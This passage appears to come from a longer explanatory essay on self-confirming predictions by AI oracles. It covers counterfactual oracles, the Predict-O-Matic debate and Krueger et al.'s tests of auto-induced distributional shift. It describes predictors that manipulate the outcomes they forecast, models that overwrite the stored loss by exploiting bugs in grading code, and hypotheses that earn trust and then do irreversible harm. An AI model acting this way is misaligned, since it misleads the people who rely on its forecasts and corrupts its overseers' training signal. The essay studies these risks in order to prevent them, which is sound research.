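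When the oracle's output is erased, outcomes average 1 with a spread of 1, whatever it had written. The feedback curve it learns from is therefore flat, so it faces an ordinary estimation problem and quickly settles on 1. After 10,000 rounds it has seen about 1,000 erasures, and its estimate is typically within 0.03 of the right value. Armstrong has the loss going to zero, but this ignores the noise that no forecast could remove. The cheating output of 2.5 doesn't help this oracle, because nobody sees its output in the rounds it learns from.

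The answer depends on what people see when the forecast is erased. If they had seen 3 instead of 0, the oracle would have settled on 4.33. In practice, the designers would have to decide what to show when the answer is missing, and people may react to the absence itself if they trust the oracle.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked whether the design needed a reward function or whether a plain sequence predictor would do. Armstrong replied on 3 May 2019 that a sequence predictor would be enough. It receives a series of observations, with a special mark added to the record whenever an erasure has occurred, and always predicts the next observation as though that mark had just appeared. If no information leaks out, the probability of the next observation, given the mark, does not depend on what the system predicted. Armstrong also describes a version without a mark, for a system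 that can use a causal model of the world to work out what an erasure would change.

Armstrong's test for manipulation compares the forecasts with and without an erasure. It works well for the donor but less well on his own curve, because the difference measures how far an announcement moves the outcome, and even a small change can be bad. The forecast with erasure is 1. The self-confirming forecasts of 4 and −2 both differ from it by 3, although one has 16 times the loss of the other. The cheating forecast differs by only 1.5, so the test would rate it the least manipulative of the three.

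### What the remedy costs

In nine rounds out of ten, people read the counterfactual oracle's prediction of 1, and the outcome then averages 2. The error is modest on this curve but could be large on a steeper one. Heitzig rejected the counterfactual answer for the startup founder because of this kind of mismatch.

How much this matters depends on the question. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a trusted system whose prediction that a stock will be worthless in a week bankrupts the company. Forecasting what would happen if nobody heard the prediction removes that harm. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. Someone asking for a warning needs to know what would happen if nobody heard it. (The paper also proposes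 a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model the system plans with, so no real answer has to be withheld.) A founder deciding whether to quit her job has more reason to agree with Heitzig.

Some questions work because the oracle's answer is sometimes erased. In a 2019 post, *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle and gave an example about picking a research team. The funders commit that, if the answer is erased, they will choose two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. They then ask the oracle which team it would expect to do best in such a comparison. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, posted almost a year later, the best entries for this design had the oracle report what people would have produced if they had done a difficult job themselves, so that people have to do the job only when the answer is erased.

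The drawback is that some rounds must actually be erased, and the work or experiment must be done in those rounds. If a question will come up only once, the oracle has no erased rounds of that question to learn from, so it has to generalise from other questions.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. An erasure means that the system will train on this case. A secure program compares the hidden answer with what happened, and no person sees the answer before then. Christiano had argued that good behaviour in training should carry over to the cases where people do read the answer, since the system can't tell in advance which cases will be used for training. But Wei Dai thinks the original paper went too far in calling its designs safe. One worry is that the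 system may predict that a hostile party will take control of its training signal, and shape its answers to suit that party.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments. The program that computes the loss is also a physical system, so an answer might interfere with it. An erased 2.5 has no effect in the simulation, but a real grader still has to process it. Wei Dai first replied that a simple comparison of two numbers is much harder to hack than a human reader, which seems right. He later conceded that the safest outcome would be a system that reduces its loss while acting as if it can't influence what happens, and that this is an unnatural thing to train.

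### Several oracles at once

Erasing one oracle's answer leaves the other oracles' answers visible. A commenter on the forum imagined several groups, each using its own counterfactual oracle for the stock market and erasing answers at different times. The oracles would then learn from one another's influence. Wei Dai vaguely agreed and asked for a specific example.

Armstrong's curve gives an example, though the calculation is not his. Suppose there are two oracles, each with its own independent 1-in-10 chance of erasure, and people react to whichever forecast they can see. When one oracle's answer is erased, the other's is still visible nine times out of ten. Each oracle therefore learns from outcomes that average 0.9 f(x) + 0.1, where x is the other's forecast. Setting this equal to x gives an attracting fixed point at about 3.8 and a repelling one at about −2.4. Two oracles that start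 anywhere near 0 will climb to 3.8, almost as far as the deluded oracle, even though each follows the safe procedure exactly. If both used the same random draw, so that their answers were always erased together, each would settle on 1. Two cooperating groups could easily arrange this, but it would be hard to impose on rival trading firms.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about large predictive models. Asking such a model about a world where nobody sees its predictions doesn't remove the feedback if other AI systems in that world are trying to anticipate what it would have predicted, because their behavior still depends on its forecasts. The paper argues that the model probably has to be asked about a world with no powerful AIs. That would rule out many questions about the actual future, which now includes many such AIs.

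### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keep the flat learning signal but drop the restriction to unread answers. They train their predictor on a fixed dataset, so nothing that happens after it publishes a prediction can affect that training. Users can still ask it what would happen if a given number were published. On Armstrong's curve, the predictor could in principle report all of f, while the counterfactual oracle reports only f(0).

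Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of which number to publish to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit. The code may choose the safer of several self-confirming answers or, if there are none, the answer that comes closest to being self-confirming. This takes the choice between −2 and 4 out of the predictor, but the rules still need a definition of "safer", which accuracy alone can't provide.

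The design also allows outcomes observed after publication to be used in later training runs. Over many runs, this recreates the deluded oracle's loop unless the records also include which forecast people had seen when they acted.

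## The Predict-O-Matic story and the replies to it

Armstrong's four predictors each output a single number and faced a curve that never changed. On 15 October 2019, Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, published a short story on LessWrong about a company's Predict-O-Matic, a machine that can answer questions about almost anything. The people around it worry that its answers will shape the events it predicts. An intern, an engineer, a mathematician and an economist each confidently explain what the machine will do, but their explanations conflict.

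The positions below come from notes Demski posted two days after the story and from other writers on the forum who quoted it and argued with it. Demski doesn't endorse any character's view of what will happen. He found a story easier to write than an essay because the characters could state their views without the caveats he would have needed when speaking for himself. He meant the ending partly to suggest that nobody had got it right. The characters argue about whether things will turn out well, but Demski mainly wanted to understand how such a system behaves.

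### Choosing between accurate predictions

The intern argues that several different predictions may each come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose between them somehow. In a comment under John_Maxwell's reply to the story, Demski gives the example of money, which has value because everyone expects it to keep its value. A trusted machine that forecast its collapse might therefore be just as accurate as one that forecast stability.

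Herbert Simon had noticed this in 1954, in a passage quoted by *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a later LessWrong post that looks for the story's problems outside fiction. Simon showed that a pollster can always find an accurate forecast that leaves the winner unchanged, but that other accurate forecasts may elect the candidate who would otherwise have lost. For the first part, suppose that a forecast of exactly 50% has no effect on the vote and that candidate A would win 55% without a forecast. A forecast of 50% for A then produces 55%, so if the vote changes with the forecast without jumps, there must be a fixed point between 50% and 100%, where A also wins. Simon's pollster can therefore require a forecast to leave the winner unchanged as well as be accurate, while the intern worries about a machine that has only the accuracy criterion.

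Logical induction, an algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, does make the choice between fixed points explicit. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, including statements about its own probabilities. It treats the probabilities as prices in an imaginary market where many small programs place bets. At each step it looks for prices at which the programs' combined bets can make almost no profit, however the statements turn out. The bets depend on the prices, so this is a fixed-point problem, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution. When there are several solutions, a designer can add a rule for picking the best one.

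Demski points out that this takes a great deal of computation, because the algorithm searches exhaustively. Testing one percentage forecast at every whole number from 0 to 100 takes 101 trials, but testing ten forecasts that all affect one another means trying about 110 billion billion combinations.

Ordinary machine learning does not look for self-confirming predictions, a point Demski makes both in his own voice and through the mathematician. The mathematician contrasts the Predict-O-Matic with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The Predict-O-Matic finds out what it should have predicted, and each update moves it towards a version that would have predicted that. No step checks whether a prediction would still be true once announced. The machine may arrive at a self-confirming prediction, but it may also cycle or wander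 forever. The pollster with contrary voters, whose predictions ended up alternating between 0 and 100, is an example of cycling. Demski compares this to fashion. Once everyone knew that businessmen wore neckties, the custom locked in for a long time, while other fashions lose their point as soon as everyone follows them.

If a learner like this settles on a prediction, that prediction matches the outcome it produces. Treutlein and Hudson later developed this case in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, for learners that improve their prediction while treating the world's response as given.

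Demski also regrets having described the machine's learning as a "local search", which suggests moving step by step down a fixed slope. When the data keep changing, an update is more like a bet that the future will resemble the past, and it need not be an improvement even on average. The size of the update also matters more, because updates that are too small leave the predictor out of date, whereas with fixed data they only slow learning.

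### Making the world surprising

The economist first compares the machine's training to a decision market, where people bet on how each of several options would turn out and someone uses the forecasts to choose among them. Later the economist prefers to compare it to a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen and the price of a bet serves as the forecast.

A prediction market pays people for knowing something that the price doesn't yet reflect, and a trader can know that an event will happen by causing it. In markets that pay each trader for the improvement in the forecast's logarithmic score, a trader who raises the forecast of an event from 1% to 99%, and then sees it happen, earns ln 99, or about 4.6 units. Raising the forecast from 90% to 99% earns about 0.1. So a trader who can cause events profits most from the ones that nobody expects. Insider-trading rules exist partly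 for this reason, since a chief executive could otherwise bet against the company and then ruin it. In 2003 the US Department of Defense cancelled a planned prediction market on political events after critics called it a market in terrorism futures.

Suppose one trader can cause or prevent an event at the same low cost. If the price is below 50%, the trader earns more by betting on the event and causing it. If the price is above 50%, the trader earns more by betting against the event and preventing it. Other traders who foresee this will push the price towards 50%, and the event will then happen about half the time. The market's forecast is accurate, but the event is now as uncertain as possible, even though it might otherwise have been almost certain.

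The scoring rules suggested the reverse for a lone forecaster, who gains by making events more certain. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* draws the same conclusion about oracles in general and adds that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they never end in a self-confirming prediction. The incentives differ because a score based on total accuracy rewards predictability, whereas a score based on improvement over somebody else's forecast, or over the machine's own earlier one, rewards surprise.

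The engineer in the story also argues that the machine might maximise prediction error. When Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked Demski about this passage, he called it a speculative conjecture that came to him while writing. He tries to spell it out in his notes. Let the score be f(x, y), where x is the prediction and y is everything else that affects the score. Training rewards improvements that come through x and ignores changes in y. A part of the system that can influence y can then gain by changing y so that the current x scores badly, provided it gets credit for correcting x afterwards.

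One commenter illustrated this with the score 1 − 2^(−xy), which is 0.999 at x = 10 and y = 1. If the system changes y to −1, the score drops to −1,023, but the system isn't penalized because training ignores changes in y. The system then changes x to −10, which returns the score to 0.999, and gets credit for an improvement of about 1,024. By switching y back and repeating the process, it can accumulate credit without limit, even though the score never rises above its starting value.

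Demski thinks a forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule would have an incentive to make events surprising relative to the current forecast. This differs from making them as random as possible, although repeating the process would push in that direction, as it did for the trader. He also suggests that a system that explicitly chose among fixed points, as logical induction does, might go straight to the most random one.

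Demski then raises two difficulties with this. First, a system that improves its score through one channel and worsens it through another isn't pursuing any single objective. In his words, it is learning "to fight with itself", which connects to what he elsewhere calls partial agency. Second, the Predict-O-Matic has only one output, so it improves its forecast through the same channel by which it could disturb the world. He says he doesn't particularly trust the reasoning, and he leaves the question open.

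Another suggestion from the comments combines the two incentives. If several forecasting strategies compete inside the machine, the best prediction for any one of them is a self-confirming one that the others would never have made, because it scores well while its rivals score badly. This would be consistent with a machine that never deliberately gives a wrong answer. Demski saw problems with this suggestion too and concluded that the real situation is more complicated. The argument requires competing strategies that can anticipate each other's predictions, and a single network trained on recorded outcomes may not contain any.

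The real cases are suggestive, but most are unclear. One of the clearest in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* is a 2017 poll from a firm called Delphi Analytica that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator, Debbie Stabenow, by 30% to 26%. The firm had almost no history, and it seems to have come out of a chat room for users of PredictIt, a betting site. The price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to 63 before ending the day at 70. Someone could have profited from both halves of the commenter's cycle of disturbance and correction by betting against her beforehand at about 22 cents, selling at up to 37, and then betting on her as the price recovered.

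But a political scientist who looked into the poll thought trolling was the main motive and the betting was secondary. The poll mostly changed the forecast rather than the event, although Kid Rock did retweet it and later said he would take a hard look at running.

### A machine with no special knowledge of itself

In the story, the engineer argues that the Predict-O-Matic's answer isn't separate from what it expects to observe, so the probability of an event given the prediction amounts to the probability of the event given itself, which is one. John_Maxwell thinks this is the wrong default. He describes the learning algorithms of the time as "Cartesian dualists", after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. An algorithm trained on data about itself looks for patterns as it would in any other data. Its model of the world may include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic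 with a good record, but Maxwell suspects that it would need special code to identify this machine as itself.

Suppose the machine models the world coarsely and adds detail only where a question seems to need it. At some point, the most important detail may be what the Predict-O-Matic will say next. To work that out, it has to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on. A simple implementation would never finish, which is useless but not dangerous. A better one would stop the simulation and use a coarse description of itself, for example that it has a record of harmful self-confirming predictions. It might then forecast more of them, but it wouldn't have chosen that forecast for being self-confirming.

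Maxwell's second argument is that the machine can't use its answer as an input while it is still working that answer out. He contrasts this with a famous stock analyst who is about to call a share overvalued. The analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, so that the share would stop being overvalued, and looks instead for a column that will still be right after people have read it. Maxwell argues that a predictor won't do this extra search unless somebody builds it in.

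He offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain clearly how a machine like this might go wrong.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued that training could produce the "ego" that Maxwell hoped to avoid. Training favours simple models. If the data contain enough information about the machine that it has to represent itself, the model holds the same information twice, once in the parts that make predictions and once in its picture of the machine that makes them. A simpler model would use one set of machinery for both, and Hubinger thinks that this is the ego. Maxwell answered that a training set normally contains nothing about the model being trained, so a machine would have to learn about itself by observation, like a neuroscience student learning about the brain. Hubinger replied that people know little about their brains but a great deal about themselves, and that a human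 neuroscientist is not a good example of a harmless predictor.

Maxwell and Hubinger never agreed. Maxwell accepted that a machine might find its own predictions unusually easy to predict, but he thought it could do so without recognising itself, as someone can know how staplers behave without noticing that the stapler on the desk is the same one as yesterday. Hubinger still expected the pressure towards simplicity to remove the separation. Hubinger's condition about the data is easier to meet now than in 2019, since developers train language models on text that includes a great deal about language models. But the loop may not depend on self-recognition. If the machine predicts what "the Predict-O-Matic" will say by running its own prediction process, its answer feeds back into itself whether or not any part of it represents the two as identical.

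Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, objected that training would favour whatever predicts well. If the machine's predictions affect the data it is scored on, a version that accounts for its own influence will do better than one that doesn't. They traced the disagreement to different pictures of training. Maxwell meant training on a fixed set of situations and outcomes, which predictions can't affect, and Finnveden agreed that this would produce something close to a dualist. Finnveden meant a machine that makes forecasts and then learns from what happens. People might set this up believing it was ordinary supervised learning, when it was in fact closer to reinforcement learning.

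Finnveden's simplest example is an algorithm that changes itself at random, by an amount proportional to its last error. It stops changing only when it is right, so he expected it to end at a fixed point. That works if outcomes are certain. On Armstrong's noisy curve, even a forecast of 4 or −2 is wrong on almost every round, and the algorithm would stop only in the small region around 2.5 where the system cheats.

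### Falling into a prediction without looking for it

Demski thought Maxwell was treating "doesn't search for self-confirming predictions" as if it meant "doesn't make them". He described a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and who tends to follow the answer when they can see how. At first the machine forecasts the person's ordinary behaviour. Its answers make the person slightly more regular, and the machine learns these regularities and reinforces them with later answers. This process reaches a fixed point even though neither the person nor the machine is looking for one. If the machine can partly predict the process, it may skip some of the steps and predict the later behaviour straight away, in which case some of the search happens inside the machine.

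Kosoy gave the idea a mathematical form. She argued that for long answers, such as the next president's inauguration speech, the machine would have to output a sample, one possible answer drawn at random according to its probabilities. A list of probabilities for every possible speech would be impossibly long, and the most likely speech might be untypical. Today's chatbots sample their text in much the same way.

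Kosoy's model has only two outcomes. If the machine outputs A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. If it outputs B, B always happens. The machine assumes that A has some fixed chance of happening, whatever the machine outputs. It estimates that chance from the record by Bayesian updating and samples its next output from the estimate. Kosoy argues that the machine ends up predicting B every time, as long as its prior doesn't rule out any range of chances. If it outputs B a fraction q of the time, B happens a fraction q + 0.01(1 − q) of the time, which is more than q until q reaches 1.

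This dualist machine still ends at a self-confirming prediction. Its reaction curve has a slope of 0.99 and a push of 0.01, so it behaves like the very suggestible donor, whose gift changes by 99p for every £1 change in the forecast.

Kosoy's conclusion is correct in the limit, but whether the machine gets close to that limit within a human lifetime depends on how quickly it discards old data. The figures below are not Kosoy's and use the convergence rate for running averages from Armstrong's simulation. The distance from the fixed point is proportional to the number of rounds to the power −0.01. A machine that predicts A half the time after its first few rounds will, on average, still predict it about 44% of the time after a million, and halving A's share takes about 10^30 times as many rounds. A machine that discarded its old data and relearned from a large batch produced under its latest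 version would halve A's share every 69 batches.

She also worried that some of the hypotheses such a machine weighs might themselves describe goal-directed agents. One of these could earn trust through accurate predictions and then use a single prediction to do irreversible harm. The machine would lower that hypothesis's weight if the prediction proved false, but only after the harm was done, and would raise it if the prediction was self-confirming.

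Maxwell's prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, whose argument against him used his idea of a machine with a coarse self-description. Suppose the machine's model of the world includes the belief that the metal box on the desk always makes whichever self-confirming prediction leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks the machine how likely their digital records are to last a hundred years. The machine infers that this depends on how much effort the owner puts into protecting them, which depends on the box's prediction. The less secure the records are, the more the owner will rely on paper, and the more paperclips they will need. The machine therefore expects the box to announce the lowest self-confirming probability. The machine is itself the box, and that number would come true if announced, so the machine gives it as the correct answer.

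Nobody gave this machine a goal involving paperclips. It could work out its answer from the crude description, without knowing the answer in advance. It also never had to simulate itself in detail, so Maxwell's infinite regress doesn't arise. The belief about the box is itself a self-confirming prediction. The example is weak on where that belief would come from, since a machine that began without it would need some evidence for it. But a record of accurate predictions is little evidence against the belief. Where only one answer would have been accurate, "the box picks the accurate answer with the most paperclips" and "the box picks the accurate answer" fit the record equally well.

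### Three routes without self-awareness

Maxwell had his own answer in mind when he set the contest. His follow-up later that autumn, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes three ways a machine could reach a self-confirming prediction without any knowledge of itself.

The first starts from the forecasting machine's belief that some predictor, possibly another machine, is always right. Suppose the machine's forecast so far is that this predictor will announce X. The machine then calculates that announcing X would lead to a different outcome, X′. That would make the predictor wrong, so the machine changes its forecast to have the predictor announce X′. But announcing X′ would lead to X″, and the revisions continue until the announcement and the outcome agree.

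A reader asked for more detail, and Maxwell became less sure while writing his reply. A story becomes more plausible if the announcement is changed to fit the outcome, or the outcome to fit the announcement, but each change may undo the benefit of the other. He still thought that stories in which the two agree are among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find one. His example was beam search, a method that extends many partial answers in parallel and keeps dropping the unlikely ones. If a million partial stories each begin with a different announcement by the trusted predictor, the search drops those in which the predictor turns out to be wrong, and only self-confirming announcements remain.

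This kind of search can find predictions that repeated correction can't reach. On the steeper election curve from the start of this account, f(p) = 1.5p − 30, a pollster who corrects the last error always moves away from 60. But the search keeps a story in which the trusted forecaster announces 60 and A wins 60%, because that story is consistent. If the search keeps several announcements, the machine ranks them by how plausible the rest of each story is, regardless of how good the result would be.

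The second route is a simulation that breaks down. A machine that simulates itself simulating itself will eventually run out of computing power. If it underestimates how much it has, the simulated copies may have less than the real machine, and the copy at the bottom may crash first. The copy above it then predicts what happens after a crashed prediction, the next one up predicts what happens after that prediction, and so on to the top. Maxwell concludes that each layer brings the answer closer to a fixed point.

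That is true only for some reactions. Suppose the candidate wins 50% after a crash, when people get no forecast. Each layer then applies the feedback function once more, with the result cut off at 0 and 100:

| Layers above the copy that predicts 50 | 30 + 0.5p | 1.5p − 30 | 150 − 1.5p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 45 | 75 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 58.8 | 26.3 | 93.8 |
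| 4 | 59.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 59.7 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 59.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 60.0 | 0 | 100 |

All three curves have a fixed point at 60. With the first curve, a few layers get close to it. With the second, the layers move away from 60 and settle at 0, which is also a fixed point. With the third, where voters rally to whoever trails, a machine with ten layers forecasts a total defeat and a machine with eleven forecasts a unanimous win. Both forecasts are wrong, and they differ because of the machine's estimate of its own memory.

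The third route is ordinary repeated use. After each answer, the machine receives new data, including its own last prediction, and can forecast how people will respond to that prediction. Operators who keep asking the same question get a different answer each time until the machine happens to reach a fixed point. Two machines with no self-knowledge could do this together if each received the other's predictions. The same condition on the slope applies, so with contrary voters the answers might never settle. Maxwell adds that a machine that foresaw the whole process might jump straight to its end, as Demski had suggested, but a sufficiently detailed forecast would also describe the process, so the operators could notice and avoid a bad result.

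### Forecasts that assume nobody listens

Maxwell proposes asking the machine what will happen if people ignore its predictions. He would also specify that they ignore any other very accurate predictor, now or in the future, because the first route works just as well through someone else's machine. If the forecast reveals a problem, people can then ask what would happen if they took a particular action.

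On all three election curves, the answer to the first question is 50, the result without a forecast. A counterfactual oracle would learn to give the same answer. Unlike the oracle, Maxwell's design needs no rounds in which somebody erases the answer, but it needs a machine that can reason correctly about a situation that may never occur. A commenter on his follow-up proposed a related approach, in which people would build a system that doesn't model itself or its past predictions and ask it, for example, for the most likely way a person would find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without superhuman predictors. Maxwell thought that this could work.

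Bunthut had already found a difficulty with conditional questions. The answer to "what happens if people do Y?" depends on the circumstances in which people would do Y. A town mostly evacuates when a flood is coming, so a machine that takes the question literally should answer that a flood is very likely if the town evacuates, even though evacuating doesn't cause floods. Similarly, people mostly ignore a machine when its answer is dull or they have stopped trusting it, so a forecast for those situations may be misleading about an exciting answer from a machine they trust. Bunthut especially worried that people might do Y mostly because the machine had told them to, so that asking about Y would bring the machine's influence back into the prediction.

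To avoid this, Bunthut suggested asking only about an action that the user will take immediately after hearing the answer, before learning anything else. Later predictions then can't affect whether the user goes ahead. This protects a single user making a single decision, but it doesn't help when many people each consult their own Predict-O-Matic and react to one another. Bunthut suspected that only coordination between them could solve that.

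## Whether training rewards a predictor for changing its data

Maxwell and Finnveden disagreed partly because they had different kinds of training in mind. A predictor might be able to lower its loss by influencing the world but never learn to do so, because its training doesn't reinforce that behaviour.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces terms that separate these questions. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually adopts the behaviour. For instance, any learner would score better by fitting its predictions to the test answers. That incentive is always present, but developers hide it by keeping the test answers out of training.

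### An argument that its author withdrew

*Predictors as Agents*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a predictor in an AI lab that learns to forecast what a video camera will record. The researchers use its forecasts to judge research plans and hiring decisions, so the forecasts affect what they do next. Several different forecasts might then each come true if announced. The post argues that some of these would score better than others, because some futures are easier to predict, and that the predictor would end up choosing the best-scoring one.

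In the post's example, two colleagues, Alice and Bob, each suspect the other of plotting. Bob checks the forecast. If the forecast is that Alice will publicly denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If the forecast is that she will support him, he makes peace and she does. Either forecast would confirm itself, and the post argues that the predictor would choose whichever outcome was simpler to predict, regardless of the effect on Alice and Bob.

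A reader replied that this depends on the learning algorithm. An algorithm that tries many random parameter settings and keeps the best performer would favour predictors that influence their data, but only if each candidate makes live forecasts that people read. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, does not necessarily favour them, because it adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the data it has just received, and so improves predictions only locally.

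The post's author later concluded that the argument was wrong. Suppose the predictor announces A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and each comes true when announced. A then happens 70% of the time, so training pulls the predictor towards the 70/30 split it already has, even if B is much easier to predict. If the average loss is 3 when A happens and 1 when B happens, the predictor averages 2.4 (leaving aside the loss from not knowing which will happen). It could get 1 by always announcing B, but training only makes it better at predicting the details of A and of B. The split may drift by chance, and the author expected simpler fixed points to get more weight, but nothing pushes the predictor towards the low-loss one.

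Reinforcement learning would push the predictor toward announcing B. The algorithm compares the rewards that followed each announcement and raises B's share because B earned more. The author agreed, but thought it "willfully perverse" to train a predictor this way, since it discards much of the structure of the problem and slows training.

Another reader had made the same point with a procedure that resembles gradient descent. It starts from a probability of 0.5, simulates a million worlds in which people see that prediction, and moves 1% of the way towards the answer that would have been right. In the reader's example, the probability first moves to 0.505 and eventually gets very close to 1, even though another stable answer had a lower expected loss. Armstrong's deluded oracle behaved similarly when it settled at 4.

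### Why a sacrifice earns no credit

In these examples, a forecast affects its own outcome. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski considers a predictor that could make later questions easier by answering the current one badly.

Suppose a network answers question 1 and then question 2, and a slightly worse answer to question 1 makes question 2 so much easier that the total loss falls. After question 1, the gradient weakens the parts of the network that produced the worse answer. After question 2, it strengthens the parts that produced the right answer, but it does not specifically strengthen whatever made the question easy.

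Training could still preserve the sacrifice if the parts of the network that make it also happened to answer question 2. Demski thinks this is fragile, because other parts may be able to give the easy answer to question 2 just as well. He calls these parts parasites, since they benefit from the manipulation without sacrificing anything on question 1. Suppose the sacrifice loses 0.1 on question 1 and gains 1 on question 2, and twenty parts of the network share the credit for the gain equally. The part that made the sacrifice then gains 0.05 and loses 0.1. Meanwhile, the parts that answer question 1 properly keep getting stronger and eventually take over, so the network, in Demski's words, "fails to successfully coordinate with itself".

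Reinforcement learning differs because it explicitly tracks how an action affects later rewards. If a sacrifice at step 1 leads to a large reward at step 2, the algorithm credits some of that reward to step 1, so an agent can learn to give up reward now for more later. Demski thinks it's good that ordinary predictors don't learn to do this, even though they lose some accuracy, because a forecast is meant to match the world without changing it to fit.

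A commenter offered a simpler explanation. Learning algorithms usually assume that examples are independent draws from one fixed source (the "i.i.d." assumption), so they can't represent one answer affecting the next question. Demski initially agreed but came to think this assumption wasn't the real reason. His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that gives every computable hypothesis a weight, starting higher for simpler ones, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. It doesn't assume independence, yet it still doesn't learn to manipulate its data.

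Bayesian updating doesn't reward a hypothesis for manipulating later questions, because it judges the hypothesis by its predictions and ignores how much it influenced the forecast that people heard. Suppose one hypothesis distorts its forecast on each odd-numbered question to make the next question easy, and so gives the true answer a probability of only 80%. A rival gives the true answer 90%. On the easy questions, both give the true answer 99%. Each pair of questions multiplies the manipulator's weight relative to its rival's by 8/9, so if they start with equal weight, the manipulator has about a tenth of its rival's weight after twenty pairs. The manipulation stops when the manipulator's weight is too small to move the announced forecast.

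I find two gaps in the argument, and Demski himself points out one of them.

If training produces a part of the network that plans intelligently towards a goal of its own, rival parts won't have the information to exploit its plan, so the planner gets all the credit. Demski therefore doesn't offer the argument as a reason to think such planners won't arise. The argument also has little bearing on a forecast that changes its own outcome, because the low loss arrives on the same question and nothing is sacrificed.

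### Evolutionary search

One commenter on *Partial Agency* thought that evolutionary algorithms would behave differently. These keep a population of models, copy the best performers and make small random changes to the copies. The commenter argued that a parameter value that lowers future losses might be more likely to reach the final model than one that lowers the current loss but greatly raises later ones.

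Demski was sceptical, and on 9 November 2019 the commenter withdrew the argument and credited Demski with showing the mistake. The problem is again the parasites. If every model in the population faces the same stream of questions, a model that makes the next question easy makes it easy for all of them. The model that gave up some of its own score to do this ends up with the worst total, so the algorithm discards it.

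This reply depends on the models sharing their data. If each model had its own audience, a model that manipulated its audience would get the whole benefit of its sacrifice, and selection would favour it. Krueger and colleagues tested essentially this case a year later.

### Tampering with the loss

In the comments, Wei Dai took up Turner's worry that an answer might interfere with the program that computes the loss. He accepted that gradient descent won't teach a model to manipulate future questions, but thought interference with the loss program was still a danger. Training could produce a model that searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that objective might be a low value in the memory that stores the loss. Such a model would answer well as long as good answers were the easiest way to get a low value. Once it understood the computer well enough, it might output a string that exploits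 a bug in the grading code and overwrites the stored loss.

Another commenter said they would be very surprised by this, because training tends to produce simple goals. Their example was evolution, which gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA, a goal that would require a far more complicated model of the world. Wei Dai asked whether training would still favor simple goals if it ran long enough on diverse enough data.

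A third commenter described how a model's goal could change without further training. A model that starts with the goal of giving accurate answers could learn enough about its own hardware to see that the accurate answer always matches the one stored in memory. Its goal could then shift to giving the stored answer. Further training would favour this shift, because the stored answer matches the training signal even when an example is mislabelled.

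Demski agreed that tampering was possible and concluded that not looking ahead is a weaker property than fitting forecasts to the world, because a model could ignore all later questions and still cheat on the current one.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the data that an algorithm causes by its own behaviour. They don't think these shifts are always bad. For example, a collision alarm that works makes its own predictions false, because drivers brake. To find out when learners exploit such shifts, they built two tiny environments, each with an intended way to improve and a hidden one.

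In the first environment, the learner predicts two random numbers each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average 0. The first has a variance of σ² and the second a variance of 1, but if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, the first number is 0. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss in the current round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to that loss but removes σ² from the next round's, so influencing the data lowers the average loss whenever σ² is above 0.25. If σ² is 1, the expected loss per round falls from 2 to about 1.25.

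The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent 1/2 more in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the agent to value only its current reward, so it should defect. Unusually, cooperation counts as failure here, because it means the agent has learned to give up current reward for more reward later.

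Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms in which many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With this outer loop and a large population, learners often failed both tests, although the loss and rewards had not changed. Larger populations (up to 1,000 learners) and shorter intervals made failure more common.

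This happens partly because the outer loop scores learners after their earlier choices have affected their rewards. But learners failed even when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round, which raises its current reward. If one of five cooperators switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. Two rounds later, both defectors earn −1/2 because they also defected in the previous round, while the cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

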